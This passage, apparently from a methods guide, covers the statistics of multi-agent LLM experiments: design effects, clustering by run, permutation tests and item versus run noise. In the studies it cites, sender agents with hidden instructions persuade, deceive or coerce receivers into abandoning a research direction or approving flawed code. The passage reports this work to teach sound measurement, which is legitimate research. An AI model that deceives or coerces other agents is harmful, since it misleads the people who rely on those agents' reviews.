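The first factor is the variance that km independent observations would have. The second, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. For the 400 answers from 100 code reviews:

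| Correlation within a run | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 308 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 160 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 100 |

If the receiver never changes its mind within a run, the last three answers add nothing. (The formula treats all rounds as equally correlated, although neighbouring rounds are usually more alike than distant ones.)

In SocCogEval, Zheng and colleagues estimated correlations of up to 0.129 between agents in the same run. With eight agents per run, the highest estimate gives a design effect of 1 + 7 × 0.129 ≈ 1.9. The arm with this estimate had 40 agents in five runs, worth about 21 independent agents, and 80 agents in 10 runs would be worth about 42. Adding agents to each run helps less and less, because the effective sample size can never exceed k/ρ, the number of runs divided by the correlation. With 10 runs and a correlation of 0.129,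 even thousands of agents per run would be worth fewer than 78 independent ones.

Even a small correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, describe a study of the earnings of 18,946 people in 49 groups defined by US state. The correlation within a state was only 0.032, but with an average of 387 people per state, the design effect was 13.3, and the correct standard errors for state-level variables were 3.7 times the usual ones. If the correlation between agents within each of Vaid's networks were 0.03, the design effect would be 1 + 255 × 0.03 ≈ 8.7, and the 3,072 agents would provide about as much information as 355 independent agents.

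The formula applies when everyone in a group receives the same treatment, as in all of these cases. Cameron and Miller's general version multiplies ρ by a second correlation, which measures how similar treatment is within a group. If treatment varies independently within groups, this second correlation is about zero and the penalty disappears.

### Does conversation make agents dependent?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that interaction "breaks replicate independence". Their main evidence is the extra drift of about 0.9 units in the agents that talked. This shows that conversation raised the average drift, but a change in the average does not imply a correlation between agents. If eight agents separately read a long document and each drifted about 0.9 units more as a result, the average would rise by the same amount, but knowing that one agent had drifted unusually far would not help us predict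 the drift of the other seven.

SocCogEval contains almost exactly this case. The agents in the solo arm never exchanged a message, yet their drift rose about three quarters as much. Conversely, if conversation raised drift in half of the runs and lowered it by the same amount in the other half, agents within a run would be correlated but the average would not change.

The direct test is whether agents in the same run had more similar drift than agents in different runs. Zheng and colleagues report the correlation for four arms. The intervals below come from applying the standard F-distribution method to their estimates, which assumes roughly normal data:

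| Scenario and arm | Runs | Estimated ρ | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenfield, conversation | 8 | −0.079 | −0.12 to 0.09 |
| Greenfield, briefing only | 5 | 0.129 | −0.04 to 0.69 |
| Riverton, conversation | 8 | 0.034 | −0.07 to 0.36 |
| Riverton, briefing only | 5 | 0.043 | −0.08 to 0.57 |

In both scenarios, the estimated correlation is lower for the agents that talked. The design effect of 1.9 is based on a correlation of 0.129 among agents that never interacted, so conversation cannot have caused that correlation, and it is probably due to chance. All four intervals include zero, but they also include some large correlations, because there were too few runs to estimate precisely how much runs differ. The interval for agents that talked in Riverton extends to 0.36, which would give a design effect of 3.5.

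The estimates may also miss dependence that exists. Agents talked only within their own briefing's subgroup of four, so only 12 of the 28 pairs in a run could talk. A correlation of 0.3 within subgroups and none between them would average 0.13 across all pairs. If the two briefings also led to different amounts of drift, the estimate would be even lower and could be negative.

The agents' statements about the budget give better evidence of dependence. Zheng and colleagues measured how much more vocabulary agents shared with their own subgroup than with the other one, on a scale where 1 would mean identical words within subgroups and no shared words between them. In Greenfield, the difference grew from 0.059 in round 5 to 0.087 in round 30. Among agents that talked without a briefing, it grew from 0.027 to 0.109, but for agents writing alone it stayed at about 0.025. So conversation seems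 to have made agents' statements more alike, though partly through shared phrases. For the questionnaire, the study's main outcome, a correlation remains unproven.

The run is still the right unit of analysis, because an analysis of runs is valid whatever the correlation is and loses little precision when the correlation is zero. For the Greenfield effect of 0.917, the published run averages give a standard error of about 0.17, while treating all 104 agents as independent would give about 0.16. The main drawback is that 13 runs give only a rough estimate of the variance, so a 95% interval must extend about 2.2 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96.

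Hurlbert rejects the practice of testing whether the runs differ and pooling the agents if the test finds no difference. With few runs, such a test will usually miss even substantial differences, as the wide intervals above suggest.

### Analysing runs

The simplest valid analysis reduces each run to one number, such as the average drift of its eight agents, and compares these numbers between arms. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, notes that with equal group sizes this analysis is equivalent to a multilevel model, which represents both runs and individual responses. In the code review, each run already ends in a single decision, so the standard error formula from the first section needs no correction for dependence within runs.

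Averaging also stops long runs from dominating. In an invented example of Hurlbert's, a researcher counts male and female voles on two plots under each of two conditions. Pooling the animals gives 61% males under one condition and 44% under the other, a statistically significant difference. But one plot supplied 227 of the 303 animals and happened to have few males. Averaging the plots gives 59.5% and 51.5%, and with two plots per condition no valid test would find that difference significant. A conversation with many more messages than the others could distort a pooled analysis in the same way.

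Sometimes a researcher needs to keep the individual observations, for example to adjust for the topic of each message. *Cluster-robust standard errors* allow this without any assumption about how observations within a run are correlated. For a simple mean, the method subtracts the overall mean from each observation, adds up these deviations within each run, squares each run's total, and adds the squares:

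variance of the mean ≈ Σ (total deviation of a run)² / N²

where N is the number of observations. The ordinary formula squares each deviation separately. If the four answers in a run each deviate by +1, the ordinary formula counts 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, but the cluster-robust formula counts 4² = 16. If two deviate by +1 and two by −1, the run's total is zero and it adds nothing to the variance.

The *cluster bootstrap* reaches a similar result by simulation. It draws whole runs at random with replacement until it has as many as the original study, then recalculates the effect. It repeats both steps a thousand times or more, and the range of the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. Drawing individual agents or messages instead would break up the runs and lose the dependence within them.

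### When there are few runs

Both methods estimate the variation between runs from the runs themselves, so their intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few runs. Cameron and Miller say "few" can mean fewer than 20 or fewer than 50 groups, depending on the situation. Lin suggests using corrected versions of the methods below about 20 groups and treating the results as essentially descriptive below about five.

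The bootstrap fails with three runs in an arm. Of the 27 equally likely ways to draw three runs with replacement, three consist of a single run repeated. On average, the bootstrap standard error of that arm's mean is about √(2/3) of what it should be, or 18% too small. In SocCogEval, the effect of the briefing alone in Greenfield was estimated by comparing five runs with three. The bootstrap interval runs from −0.83 to −0.05, which excludes zero, but an exact test gives p = 0.125.

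An *exact permutation test* avoids the problem because it does not estimate a variance. If the treatment has no effect, the arm labels are arbitrary, and any other way of assigning them to the same runs would have been equally likely. The test calculates the difference between the arms for every possible assignment. The p-value is the share of assignments with a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

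With few runs, a permutation test may have too few possible assignments to produce a small p-value. Six runs can be split into two arms of three in only 20 ways. Swapping the arms gives an equally large difference in the opposite direction, so a two-sided test counts at least two assignments. The p-value therefore cannot be below 2/20 = 0.10, which rules out significance at the 5% level however large the effect.

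Thirteen runs can be split into groups of eight and five in 1,287 ways. Swapping the arms would give groups of the wrong sizes, so a single assignment can be the most extreme. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/1,287, or about 0.0008. Zheng and colleagues report this minimum for conversation in Greenfield, where each of the eight runs with conversation had higher average drift than any of the five without. In Riverton, five assignments give a difference at least as large as the observed one, so p = 5/1,287 ≈ 0.0039.

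For equal arms, the lowest possible values are:

| Runs per arm | Possible assignments | Lowest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.0006 |

Four runs per arm is therefore the minimum for a single test at the 5% level, and a study that tests many cells needs more. With 54 tests, as in the review environments of Smith and colleagues, the simplest correction requires p below 0.05/54 ≈ 0.0009, which takes at least seven runs per arm.

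Zheng and colleagues first analysed individual agents and later moved to runs, and they publish both sets of p-values:

| Comparison | Runs | p from agents | p from runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and briefing against briefing only, Greenfield | 8 and 5 | under 0.0000001 | 0.0008 |
| Conversation and briefing against neither, Riverton | 8 and 3 | 0.002 | 0.055 |
| Briefing only against neither, Greenfield | 5 and 3 | 0.014 | 0.125 |
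| Conversation and briefing, with a simpler memory, against neither, Greenfield | 3 and 3 | 0.00000006 | 0.10 |

Three of these results stop being significant at the 5% level. In the last row, the three runs with conversation averaged 2.0, 2.25 and 3.19 units of drift, and the three without averaged 0.94, 0.69 and 0.69. The two groups do not overlap, so the p-value of 0.10 reflects the small number of runs and is not evidence against an effect.

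### Two studies that count whole interactions

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma per game. In each round, a player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which should not affect a player that responds only to relative payoffs. Across five models, ten scales and five languages, they ran 10,000 games, for a total of 200,000 decisions.

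The 20 decisions in a game depend on each other because each agent sees both agents' earlier moves. Han and colleagues therefore treated each pair playing one game as one independent observation. They resampled whole pairs 1,500 times for their main confidence intervals and clustered the standard errors of their main regressions by pair.

For each model, Han and colleagues also tested the gap between its highest and lowest cooperation rates over the ten scales. This gap is positive even if scale has no effect, because ten averages always differ a little by chance, so a bootstrap interval above zero is not evidence of an effect. They instead shuffled the scale labels among whole pairs 2,000 times and counted how often the shuffled gap was at least as large as the observed one. With 2,000 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.0005. Four models reached it, including Grok 4.20, whose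 cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%. Claude Haiku 4.5, whose rate ranged from 37% to 45%, had p = 0.0025.

The pairs may not be fully independent either. Han and colleagues repeated each game at all ten scales with the same personas and requested random seeds, so ten games form a matched set. They repeated their main analyses with these sets as the unit, 200 per model, and no conclusion changed. This is a useful check when the right unit is uncertain. (Neither choice deals with the fact that all the pairs come from just five models, which matters for claims about other models.)

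In a simulation of a whole community, a single run can contain thousands of messages and still count as one observation. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated 30 days of a technology forum with agents that posted and replied to each other. They note that nearly all studies of this kind report a single run. They ran their simulation 30 times independently, calculated each statistic once per run, and based their 99% confidence intervals on the variation between runs. A run averaged 593 new threads and 904 comments, so the study produced about 45,000 texts but only 30 independent observations.

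The runs averaged 904 comments, with an interval from 880 to 927, which implies that individual runs typically differed from that average by almost 50 comments. A single run could not have shown this variation, no matter how many comments it contained.

Tomašević and colleagues compared the simulations with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real forum, which averaged 733 comments (interval 601 to 865). These periods are less clearly independent than the simulations because they all come from one community, and some users and disputes probably carry over from one month to the next. Treating the periods as independent risks what Hurlbert called temporal pseudoreplication and may make the interval too narrow.

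## What do more rounds between the same two agents add?

Adding rounds changes the treatment, so it also changes the effect that the experiment measures. If the researcher records the receiver's view after every round, a longer run also yields more measurements, which may make the estimate more precise.

Improving precision and studying behavior in later rounds are separate reasons for adding rounds. A researcher who wants to know how a reviewer behaves after ten rounds of argument has to run ten rounds, regardless of how this affects precision.

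### How much precision extra rounds add

Suppose for now that the sender's influence is the same in every round, so that it makes sense to average over them. If any two rounds of a run have the same correlation ρ, dividing by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that m rounds are worth:

effective rounds = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 10 rounds and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between rounds, the effective sample size is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. It stays below 1/ρ, which is 2 here, no matter how many rounds are added.

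A constant correlation between rounds fits runs that differ in something that lasts from start to finish, because each further round measures the same chance difference again. For example, the receiver may misread the policy in round 1 and rely on that misreading from then on, or the sender may settle on a weak argument and keep repeating it.

The correlation may instead fade as rounds get further apart. Suppose neighbouring rounds have correlation r, rounds two apart have r², and rounds k apart have rᵏ. A run contains m − k pairs of rounds that are k apart, and each pair counts twice in the variance of the sum, so

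effective rounds = m / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/m) rᵏ), summing over k from 1 to m − 1

With 10 rounds and r = 0.5, the effective number is 10/2.6, or about 3.8. It has no ceiling in this case, and in a long run it approaches m(1 − r)/(1 + r), which is a third of the rounds when r = 0.5. Fading correlation is more plausible when the receiver reacts mainly to the latest message, or when the software drops old messages from the prompt.

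| Rounds | Effective rounds, correlation always 0.5 | Effective rounds, correlation starts at 0.5 and halves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 33.8 |

Real conversations probably combine the two patterns, and even a small lasting correlation limits how much information more rounds can add. If the correlation falls from 0.5 but levels off at 0.1 as rounds get further apart, a run can never be worth more than 1/0.1 = 10 independent observations. A researcher can get a rough idea of the pattern from a pilot with a few dozen runs by calculating, across runs, how strongly round 1 correlates with round 2 and with the last round.

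One long run cannot reveal the lasting component. In *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), AI agents completed ten kinds of behavioural experiment in a web browser, with 16 to 200 trials per session. Because an agent's successive trials depend on each other, the paper uses an effective sample size for tests of proportions and a block bootstrap for paired differences. The bootstrap resamples stretches of consecutive trials instead of single trials, which preserves the dependence between neighbouring trials. This handles correlation that fades. But if an agent misunderstood the instructions at the start of a session, every stretch contains the misunderstanding, and resampling within the session cannot expose it. Exposing it requires other sessions, and *CogArena* has ten for each model and task.

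Precision alone is a poor reason to lengthen a conversation. Ten separate one-round runs are worth ten independent observations, while one ten-round run is worth 1.8 or 3.8. The long run usually also takes more compute, because the model processes a growing transcript in every round.

### Does influence level off?

The better reason to add rounds is that influence may take time. Smith and colleagues tested this in a pilot for their research forum, where two agents work on machine-learning research. The sender has a hidden instruction to draw the receiver away from its own research direction. The agents never write to each other directly, so the sender can only post findings and choose how to present them. Each turn is a whole working session in which one agent can read the forum, run evaluations and post.

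The pilot used one ordered pair, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as sender and GPT-5.4 mini as receiver, and gave the sender a list of five persuasion tactics. A grader model read the receiver's work and scored from 0 to 1 how far it had moved towards the sender's direction. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a pivot.

| Turns | Runs | Pivots | Pivot rate | 95% interval | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
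| 8 | 15 | 3 | 20% | 7% to 45% | 0.34 |
| 16 | 207 | 132 | 64% | 57% to 70% | 0.64 |
| 32 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 21% to 94% | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 44% to 100% | 1.00 |

The rise from 8 to 16 turns is convincing because the two intervals do not overlap. Smith and colleagues also conclude, from six runs, that the rate keeps rising and saturates by 64 turns. But if the true rate at 64 turns were still 64%, three pivots out of three would happen 26% of the time. A curve that is flat from 16 turns onwards fits the data about as well as one that keeps rising to 64 turns.

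Even with more runs, this design could not show saturation, because it has no length beyond 64 to test whether further turns add influence. A pivot rate of 100% also cannot rise, so a flat curve at that height might only reflect the limit of the scale. The average score has the same problem. Showing saturation would require similar results below that limit at two or more long lengths, with many runs at each. With 100 runs at each of two lengths and pivot rates near 70%, the 95% interval for the difference would still extend about 13 points to either side.

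The pilot also reports no comparison runs at the other lengths. In the main experiment, this receiver pivoted in about 4% of 16-turn runs in which the sender had no hidden objective, so most of the 64% looks like influence. A researcher may well change direction over 64 turns without encouragement, but nobody measured how often this happens.

We could not infer from a plateau in one pair where other pairs level off. In the main experiment, which used 16 turns throughout, the effect of persuasion ranged from roughly zero to 67 points depending on the pair. Some of the senders with small effects may just need more turns to persuade. Smith and colleagues chose 16 turns as the shortest length that allows several rounds of persuasion at an acceptable cost, and the pilot supports that choice over 8 turns, at least for the pair they tried. The estimates are effects of 16 turns of exposure, and they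 could be larger or smaller at another length.

### When receivers change their minds

The three review tests give much better evidence on timing, because they record when each approval happened in more than 10,000 runs per arm. The table gives the approvals reached by the end of each round in the influence arm minus those in the comparison arm, in percentage points:

| Instruction | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
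|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 1.5 | 9.3 | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| Deceive | 5.0 | 15.9 | 24.5 | 31.3 |
| Coerce | 0.7 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

An evaluation that stopped after the receiver's first reply would have found almost no effect of persuasion. The largest gain comes in round 2 and later gains are smaller, but the effect was still growing when the conversation ended. (The early columns somewhat understate what a shorter conversation would produce, because a receiver that knows it must decide in round 2 cannot postpone its approval. The later columns have a different problem, which the next part takes up.)

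How long influence keeps growing seems to depend on the sender. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models persuade simulated people with distinct personalities, normally over three rounds after the person's opening message. In a separate experiment on debates, five models had six rounds, and a judge model scored the conversation up to each round on a nine-point scale. The stronger persuaders kept gaining, while the weaker ones levelled off earlier, and the smaller models sometimes repeated their arguments. If this holds generally, a short test understates the gap between strong and weak senders.

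The six scores from one conversation are far from independent, because each transcript contains all the earlier ones. The study also had no arm in which the persuader talked about something neutral, so some of the rise may come from the judge scoring longer transcripts higher. The judge separated successful from unsuccessful persuasion very well in real online debates, but length alone could still raise its scores.

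Three rounds is a common-sense length rather than an evidence-based standard. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) leaves the number of rounds as a setting, and its main comparison of models covers only the first round. That is enough for the paper's question of whether a model will attempt to persuade someone of something harmful, because the model's first message shows whether it is willing. The experiments do not measure how long a receiver takes to give way.

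Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, found no sign that influence wears off. In each of eight rounds, groups of 32 agents read new messages from the same senders and then judged a factual claim. In a round-by-round regression, the influence of messages supporting the correct answer grew by 0.026 per round. If this figure is in log-odds, like the other message weights in the paper, the increase reaches 0.18 by round eight, which would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 1.2 for each such message. Fukushima suggests that either better messages in later rounds or the repeated exposure itself could explain the growth, and proposes separating the two by showing messages from each round to fresh agents.

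This is a weak test of repeated exposure, though, because the prompt for each judgement contained only the current round's messages. Without the earlier messages, an agent could not respond to repetition, so better messages seem the more likely explanation.

As the transcript of an ordinary conversation grows, each new message may have less effect. Fukushima also gave single agents between 0 and 12 messages at once and estimated how strongly each message pulled the agent's answer towards the message's side. The average pull fell from about 1.8 in log-odds for a lone message to 0.3 for one of twelve, so twelve messages on the same side had only about twice the pull of one. Those messages came from different senders in a single prompt, but if something similar happens over a long conversation, the tenth argument will add much less than the first.

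The studies need not contradict each other. Influence can level off when a sender runs out of arguments or the transcript dilutes them, and it can hold steady when every round begins with a short, new prompt. The review tests differ from both because an approval ends the run, so fewer receivers are left to persuade in each later round.

The number of rounds can even decide whether a theory appears to pass its test. Fukushima's model predicted that groups would stop settling on the wrong answer once agents read fewer than 6.4 of the 31 available messages on average. That prediction is about where a group ends up eventually, but the experiment stopped after eight rounds. When Fukushima simulated the same model for only eight rounds, wrong outcomes became rare only when agents read about five messages. Just below the predicted threshold of 6.4, the simulation still gave a wrong outcome in 67%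 of the groups that began mostly wrong. (The real groups missed the prediction by more than this, mainly because the wording of a claim affected agents' answers before they had read any messages.)

### Unequal chances to approve

In Smith and colleagues' review tests, a rejection ends a comparison run but not an influence run. In influence runs, the receiver can therefore reverse a rejection until its final decision in round 4, but it cannot reverse an approval.

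Giving the influence arm more decisions than the comparison arm can produce an apparent effect without any influence. If every decision has an independent 5% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval is 5% with one decision in the comparison arm, but 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, with four in the influence arm. The researcher would report an effect of 13.5 percentage points.

Assuming that the decisions are independent exaggerates the problem, because a receiver that has just rejected the code can read its own reasons for doing so, and the flaw is still there. At the other extreme, the 5% might consist of receivers that misread the code at the start and approve it immediately, while all the others would reject it every time. Three more decisions would then add no approvals. For a case in between, suppose the chance of approval varies from run to run with an average of 5%, and two decisions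 in the same run have a correlation of 0.5. If the chances follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for probabilities that vary, the chance of at least one approval in four decisions is about 10%. The extra decisions alone could therefore produce the same increase as the sender in the earlier example, which doubled the approval rate from 5% to 10%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's coercion runs indicate how much the extra chances mattered, because the model nearly always refused to coerce but its runs still continued after a rejection. Receivers approved 4% of its requests in the coercion arm and 6.6% in the comparison arm. Four independent decisions at 6.6% would have given 24%, so independence is clearly the wrong assumption here. Claude Opus 4.6 also made almost no threats but refused much less often, and its approvals rose from 8% to 18%. What the sender did with the extra turns apparently mattered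 more than the turns themselves. The comparison is confounded, because a sender that refuses may also admit that its request has a flaw. With one receiver in the code review, Sonnet's refusals coincided with a 23.5-point drop in approvals.

In the existing data, the two arms have had the same number of decisions only in round 1. The small effects in that round therefore can't be due to a difference in the number of decisions, but they measure the effect of a single message.

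A new experiment can avoid the problem by giving both arms the same schedule. Every run lasts four rounds, the receiver states a decision after each round or only after the last one, and no decision ends the run early. Continuing after an approval matters as much as continuing after a rejection, because a receiver that approves in round 1 may reverse its decision in round 3.

The researcher still has to decide what the comparison sender does after a rejection. If it politely repeats its request, the effect of asking again is present in both arms and cancels out. If it only acknowledges the decision, the estimate of influence includes the effect of persistence. Both designs are legitimate, but they estimate different effects. Someone deploying a reviewer whose colleagues will keep asking after a rejection probably wants the estimate to include persistence.

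Opportunities can also be unequal in the other direction. In the scheduling test, an error in the settings limited coercion runs to 8 turns instead of the 12 allowed in all other runs. About 45% of the coercion runs ended without a meeting, and all of these had reached the limit. Some of these pairs would presumably have agreed on a time with four more turns, so Smith and colleagues describe the estimated effect of coercion in this test as a floor.

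### Which outcome to analyse

When a run has several rounds, the researcher can choose which outcome to measure. The simplest is the receiver's position in the final round, which Fukushima uses. It fits a reviewer whose last decision is the one that counts. The average over rounds makes more sense when the receiver acts after every round, for example by trading or allocating money. The slope measures how fast the receiver's position moves, and the time to first change is the round in which the receiver first yields.

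The average has a smaller standard error than the final round, but this does not always make an effect easier to detect. Suppose a run has 10 rounds and the effect grows in equal steps from zero in round 1 to its full size in round 10. The average effect is then only half of the final one. What matters for detection is the size of the effect divided by its standard error, shown here relative to the final round:

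| Outcome | Growing effect, constant correlation of 0.5 | Growing effect, correlation that halves | Immediate effect, constant correlation of 0.5 | Immediate effect, correlation that halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final round | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over rounds | 0.67 | 0.98 | 1.35 | 1.96 |
| Slope | 1.43 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |

The number of runs needed depends on the square of these values. In the first column, compared with analysing the final round, analysing the average takes about 2.2 times as many runs and analysing the slope takes half as many. The slope needs fewer runs there because lasting differences between runs shift all ten rounds equally and cancel out. But if the sender persuades the receiver in round 1 and nothing changes afterwards, the slope misses the effect entirely.

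No outcome is best in every column, so researchers need to choose one based on their question and a pilot, before they collect the main data. A researcher who tries all of them and reports the strongest result will find false effects more often than the nominal 5% rate.

When an approval ends the run, as in the review tests, there are no later rounds, so an average or slope across rounds has no clear meaning. The natural outcome to measure is the time to first change. Runs that reach the limit without an approval stay in the analysis as "not yet", because dropping them would leave only the receivers that approved.

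The chance of approval among receivers that have not yet approved can fall from round to round even if no receiver becomes more resistant. In the published counts for persuasion, this chance is about 9% in round 1, 9% in round 2, 7% in round 3 and 5% in round 4. A similar decline would appear if half of the receivers approved with a constant probability of 18% per round and the other half never approved. The chances would then be 9%, 8%, 7% and 6%, because receivers that approve leave the group, and those that never approve make up a growing share of the rest.

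The same sorting biases a comparison between the arms. By round 3, many persuadable receivers in the persuasion arm have already approved and left, so the receivers that remain in the two arms are no longer alike. Comparing the share of all runs that have reached an approval by each round avoids this bias, because it counts every run in its assigned arm.

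## Where does the noise come from, and how much does averaging remove?

When each run ends in a single decision by the receiver, dependence within a run is no longer a problem, but the average effect is still uncertain for two reasons. There is *run noise* because the receiver might decide differently in a rerun of the same conversation. There is also *item noise* because a sender that gets one piece of flawed code approved may fail with another, so the average depends on which items the researcher chose. Running each item more often reduces run noise but not item noise.

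### Splitting the variance

Suppose the researcher draws N items at random from a large collection and runs each one M times in each arm. On item i, the true effect δᵢ is the difference between the two approval probabilities. The researcher observes a difference in approval rates,

dᵢ = δᵢ + eᵢ

where eᵢ is the chance error that comes from having only M runs per arm. Let σ²(item) be the variance of the true effects across items. Let σ²(run) be the variance of one influence run minus one comparison run on the same item, averaged over items. For approvals, this is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀) on each item. Averaging M independent runs divides σ²(run) by M, so dᵢ varies across items with variance σ²(item) + σ²(run)/M. Averaging over N independent items then divides everything by N:

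variance of the average effect = σ²(item)/N + σ²(run)/(NM)

M appears only in the second term, so even with unlimited replicates, the variance cannot fall below σ²(item)/N. The table illustrates this with σ²(run) = 0.16 and σ²(item) = 0.04, the latter meaning that the effect on an item typically differs from the average by 20 percentage points.

| Items | Runs per item, in each arm | Total runs in each arm | Standard error |
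|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 16 | 1,600 | 0.022 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.020 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.022 |

With 400 runs per arm, spreading them over 400 items gives a smaller standard error than running 100 items four times each. Matching that precision with 100 items takes 1,600 runs per arm. (New items can cost more than new runs, so the cheapest M is a separate question.)

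The floor exists only if the researcher is drawing conclusions about items outside the study. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where only those questions matter. The item term then drops out, and enough replicates can make the standard error arbitrarily small. Most evaluations are meant to measure something broader, such as how a model reviews code in general.

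Smith and colleagues ran many replicates of only a few scenarios. Their data-protection review has three scenarios, the code review has two, and the methods review and the scheduling test have one each. They ran each scenario 100 times per arm for every ordered pair. Their standard errors therefore describe how much the results would change in new runs of the same scenarios. If the variance of the effect between scenarios were 0.04, an estimate for data-protection reviews in general, based on three scenarios, would have a standard error of at least 11.5 points.

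### Estimating the two parts

A researcher can compute the standard error of an average effect without separating the two kinds of noise, because the variance of the N observed differences dᵢ, divided by N, already includes both. Separating them matters for planning, since it shows whether the next study needs more items or more runs.

The obvious way to estimate σ²(item) is to take the variance of the observed differences, but these also contain run noise. In the example above with four runs per item, their variance would be 0.04 + 0.16/4 = 0.08, twice the true item variance. Adding items does not help, because every item brings the same excess. The researcher has to subtract it:

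σ²(item) ≈ variance of the observed differences − σ²(run)/M

The correction matters most when item noise is small. In a test with five answers per question on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the uncorrected estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

Run noise is also better estimated from individual questions than from total scores, although many developers run a whole benchmark a few times and look at how much the total moves. Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions that a model answers correctly half of the time. Calculating the variance separately for each question and then averaging gave an estimate with 500 times less variance than comparing the five total scores. The estimate from total scores is typically wrong by about 70%, and the estimate from individual questions by about 3%. The question-level estimate is more precise because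 it averages 100 separate estimates of the noise, whereas the total scores provide only five numbers.

### How large each part is in practice

Wang measured item noise and run noise in the accuracy differences between models that answered the same questions. Using the same questions removes the variation in difficulty that both models share. Run noise was larger in most benchmarks. On MATH500, the standard error from items was typically less than half of the standard error from a single run per question. If it is exactly half, using four runs per question instead of one cuts the total standard error by 37%, and unlimited runs cut it by 55%.

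The gap was even wider for two versions of a model that started training from the same checkpoint. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the item part of the standard error was about a sixth of the run part. The two versions differed by 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task and by 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints, close to the 3.6 that the variance formula predicts for five runs. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, averaging reduced the standard error of a typical comparison from 4 points to between 1 and 2.

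These are differences in accuracy, and Wang notes that other kinds of evaluation are untested. An influence experiment resembles the training comparison in that both arms use the same receiver. But a sender's arguments may suit some items much better than others, which would increase item noise.

Studies of a single agent's accuracy look quite different, because nothing cancels out differences in difficulty between questions. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most agents 64 times on each question and calculated the intraclass correlation, here the share of variance that lies between questions. On FRAMES, which tests whether an agent can find and combine facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 across models. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need reasoning and tools, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest value was for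 GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, where it was right 6.6% of the time. About 70% of that variance came from differences between runs on the same question, so GPT-4o's occasional successes were spread over many questions instead of concentrated on a few it could reliably solve. GPT-5 scored 44.2% on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.63.

Mustahsan and colleagues give two contradictory formulas for the standard error. One separates item and run variance as above, but the other treats every trial as an independent observation. One of their illustrations uses 73% accuracy and a correlation of 0.66. With those values and the size of their FRAMES test, 50 questions with 64 trials each, treating all 3,200 trials as independent gives a standard error of 0.8 points. Separating the two variances gives 5.1 points, because 50 questions are a small sample however often the agent answers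 them.

In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 hard programming tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so all the variation between repeats came from the other 35. Variation within tasks was 34% of the binomial variance, p(1 − p), the variance if every run had the same chance p of success. That is close to the 35% expected if the success rates of the 35 tasks were spread evenly between one in eight and seven in eight.

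The binomial formula therefore overstates the standard error by a factor of about 1.7 when it is used to estimate how much the score would move in a rerun of the same 128 tasks. With eight runs per task, it understates the standard error by a factor of about 2.4 when it is used to estimate how the agent would do on other tasks of this kind. The formula is correct if each task has one run, or if all the runs are of one item, as in the 100-run code review in the first section.

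### When each kind dominates

Run noise is larger than item noise when M, the number of runs per item, is smaller than σ²(run)/σ²(item). With the variances in the table, the two are equal at four runs per item. With more runs, most of the remaining noise comes from items.

Temperature can change how much of the noise comes from runs and how much from items. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang found that run noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise at 0.2, while the total was similar. At a low temperature a model mostly repeats itself, so it may nearly always get an item right that it would otherwise get right 70% of the time. Results on that item then vary less between runs, but they differ more from results on items the model nearly always gets wrong. Lowering the temperature is therefore a poor way to reduce noise, and it also changes the behaviour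 under study.

In influence experiments, the balance between run noise and item noise depends on how consistently the receiver responds to the same item. If a persuasive message raises the chance of approval from 5% to 10% on every item, all the noise is run noise, and the choice of items hardly matters. If the message always succeeds on half of the items and never on the rest, all the noise is item noise, and running an item again adds no information.

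Laustsen and colleagues found results close to the second extreme. In the sarcasm test, most of their models gave the same label in all ten repetitions for more than 90% of texts. After hearing an objection, every model except OpenAI's gpt-20b mostly adopted the sender's label either every time or never. A researcher would learn much more about such receivers from new texts than from an eleventh repetition.

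### Measuring a shift in label probability

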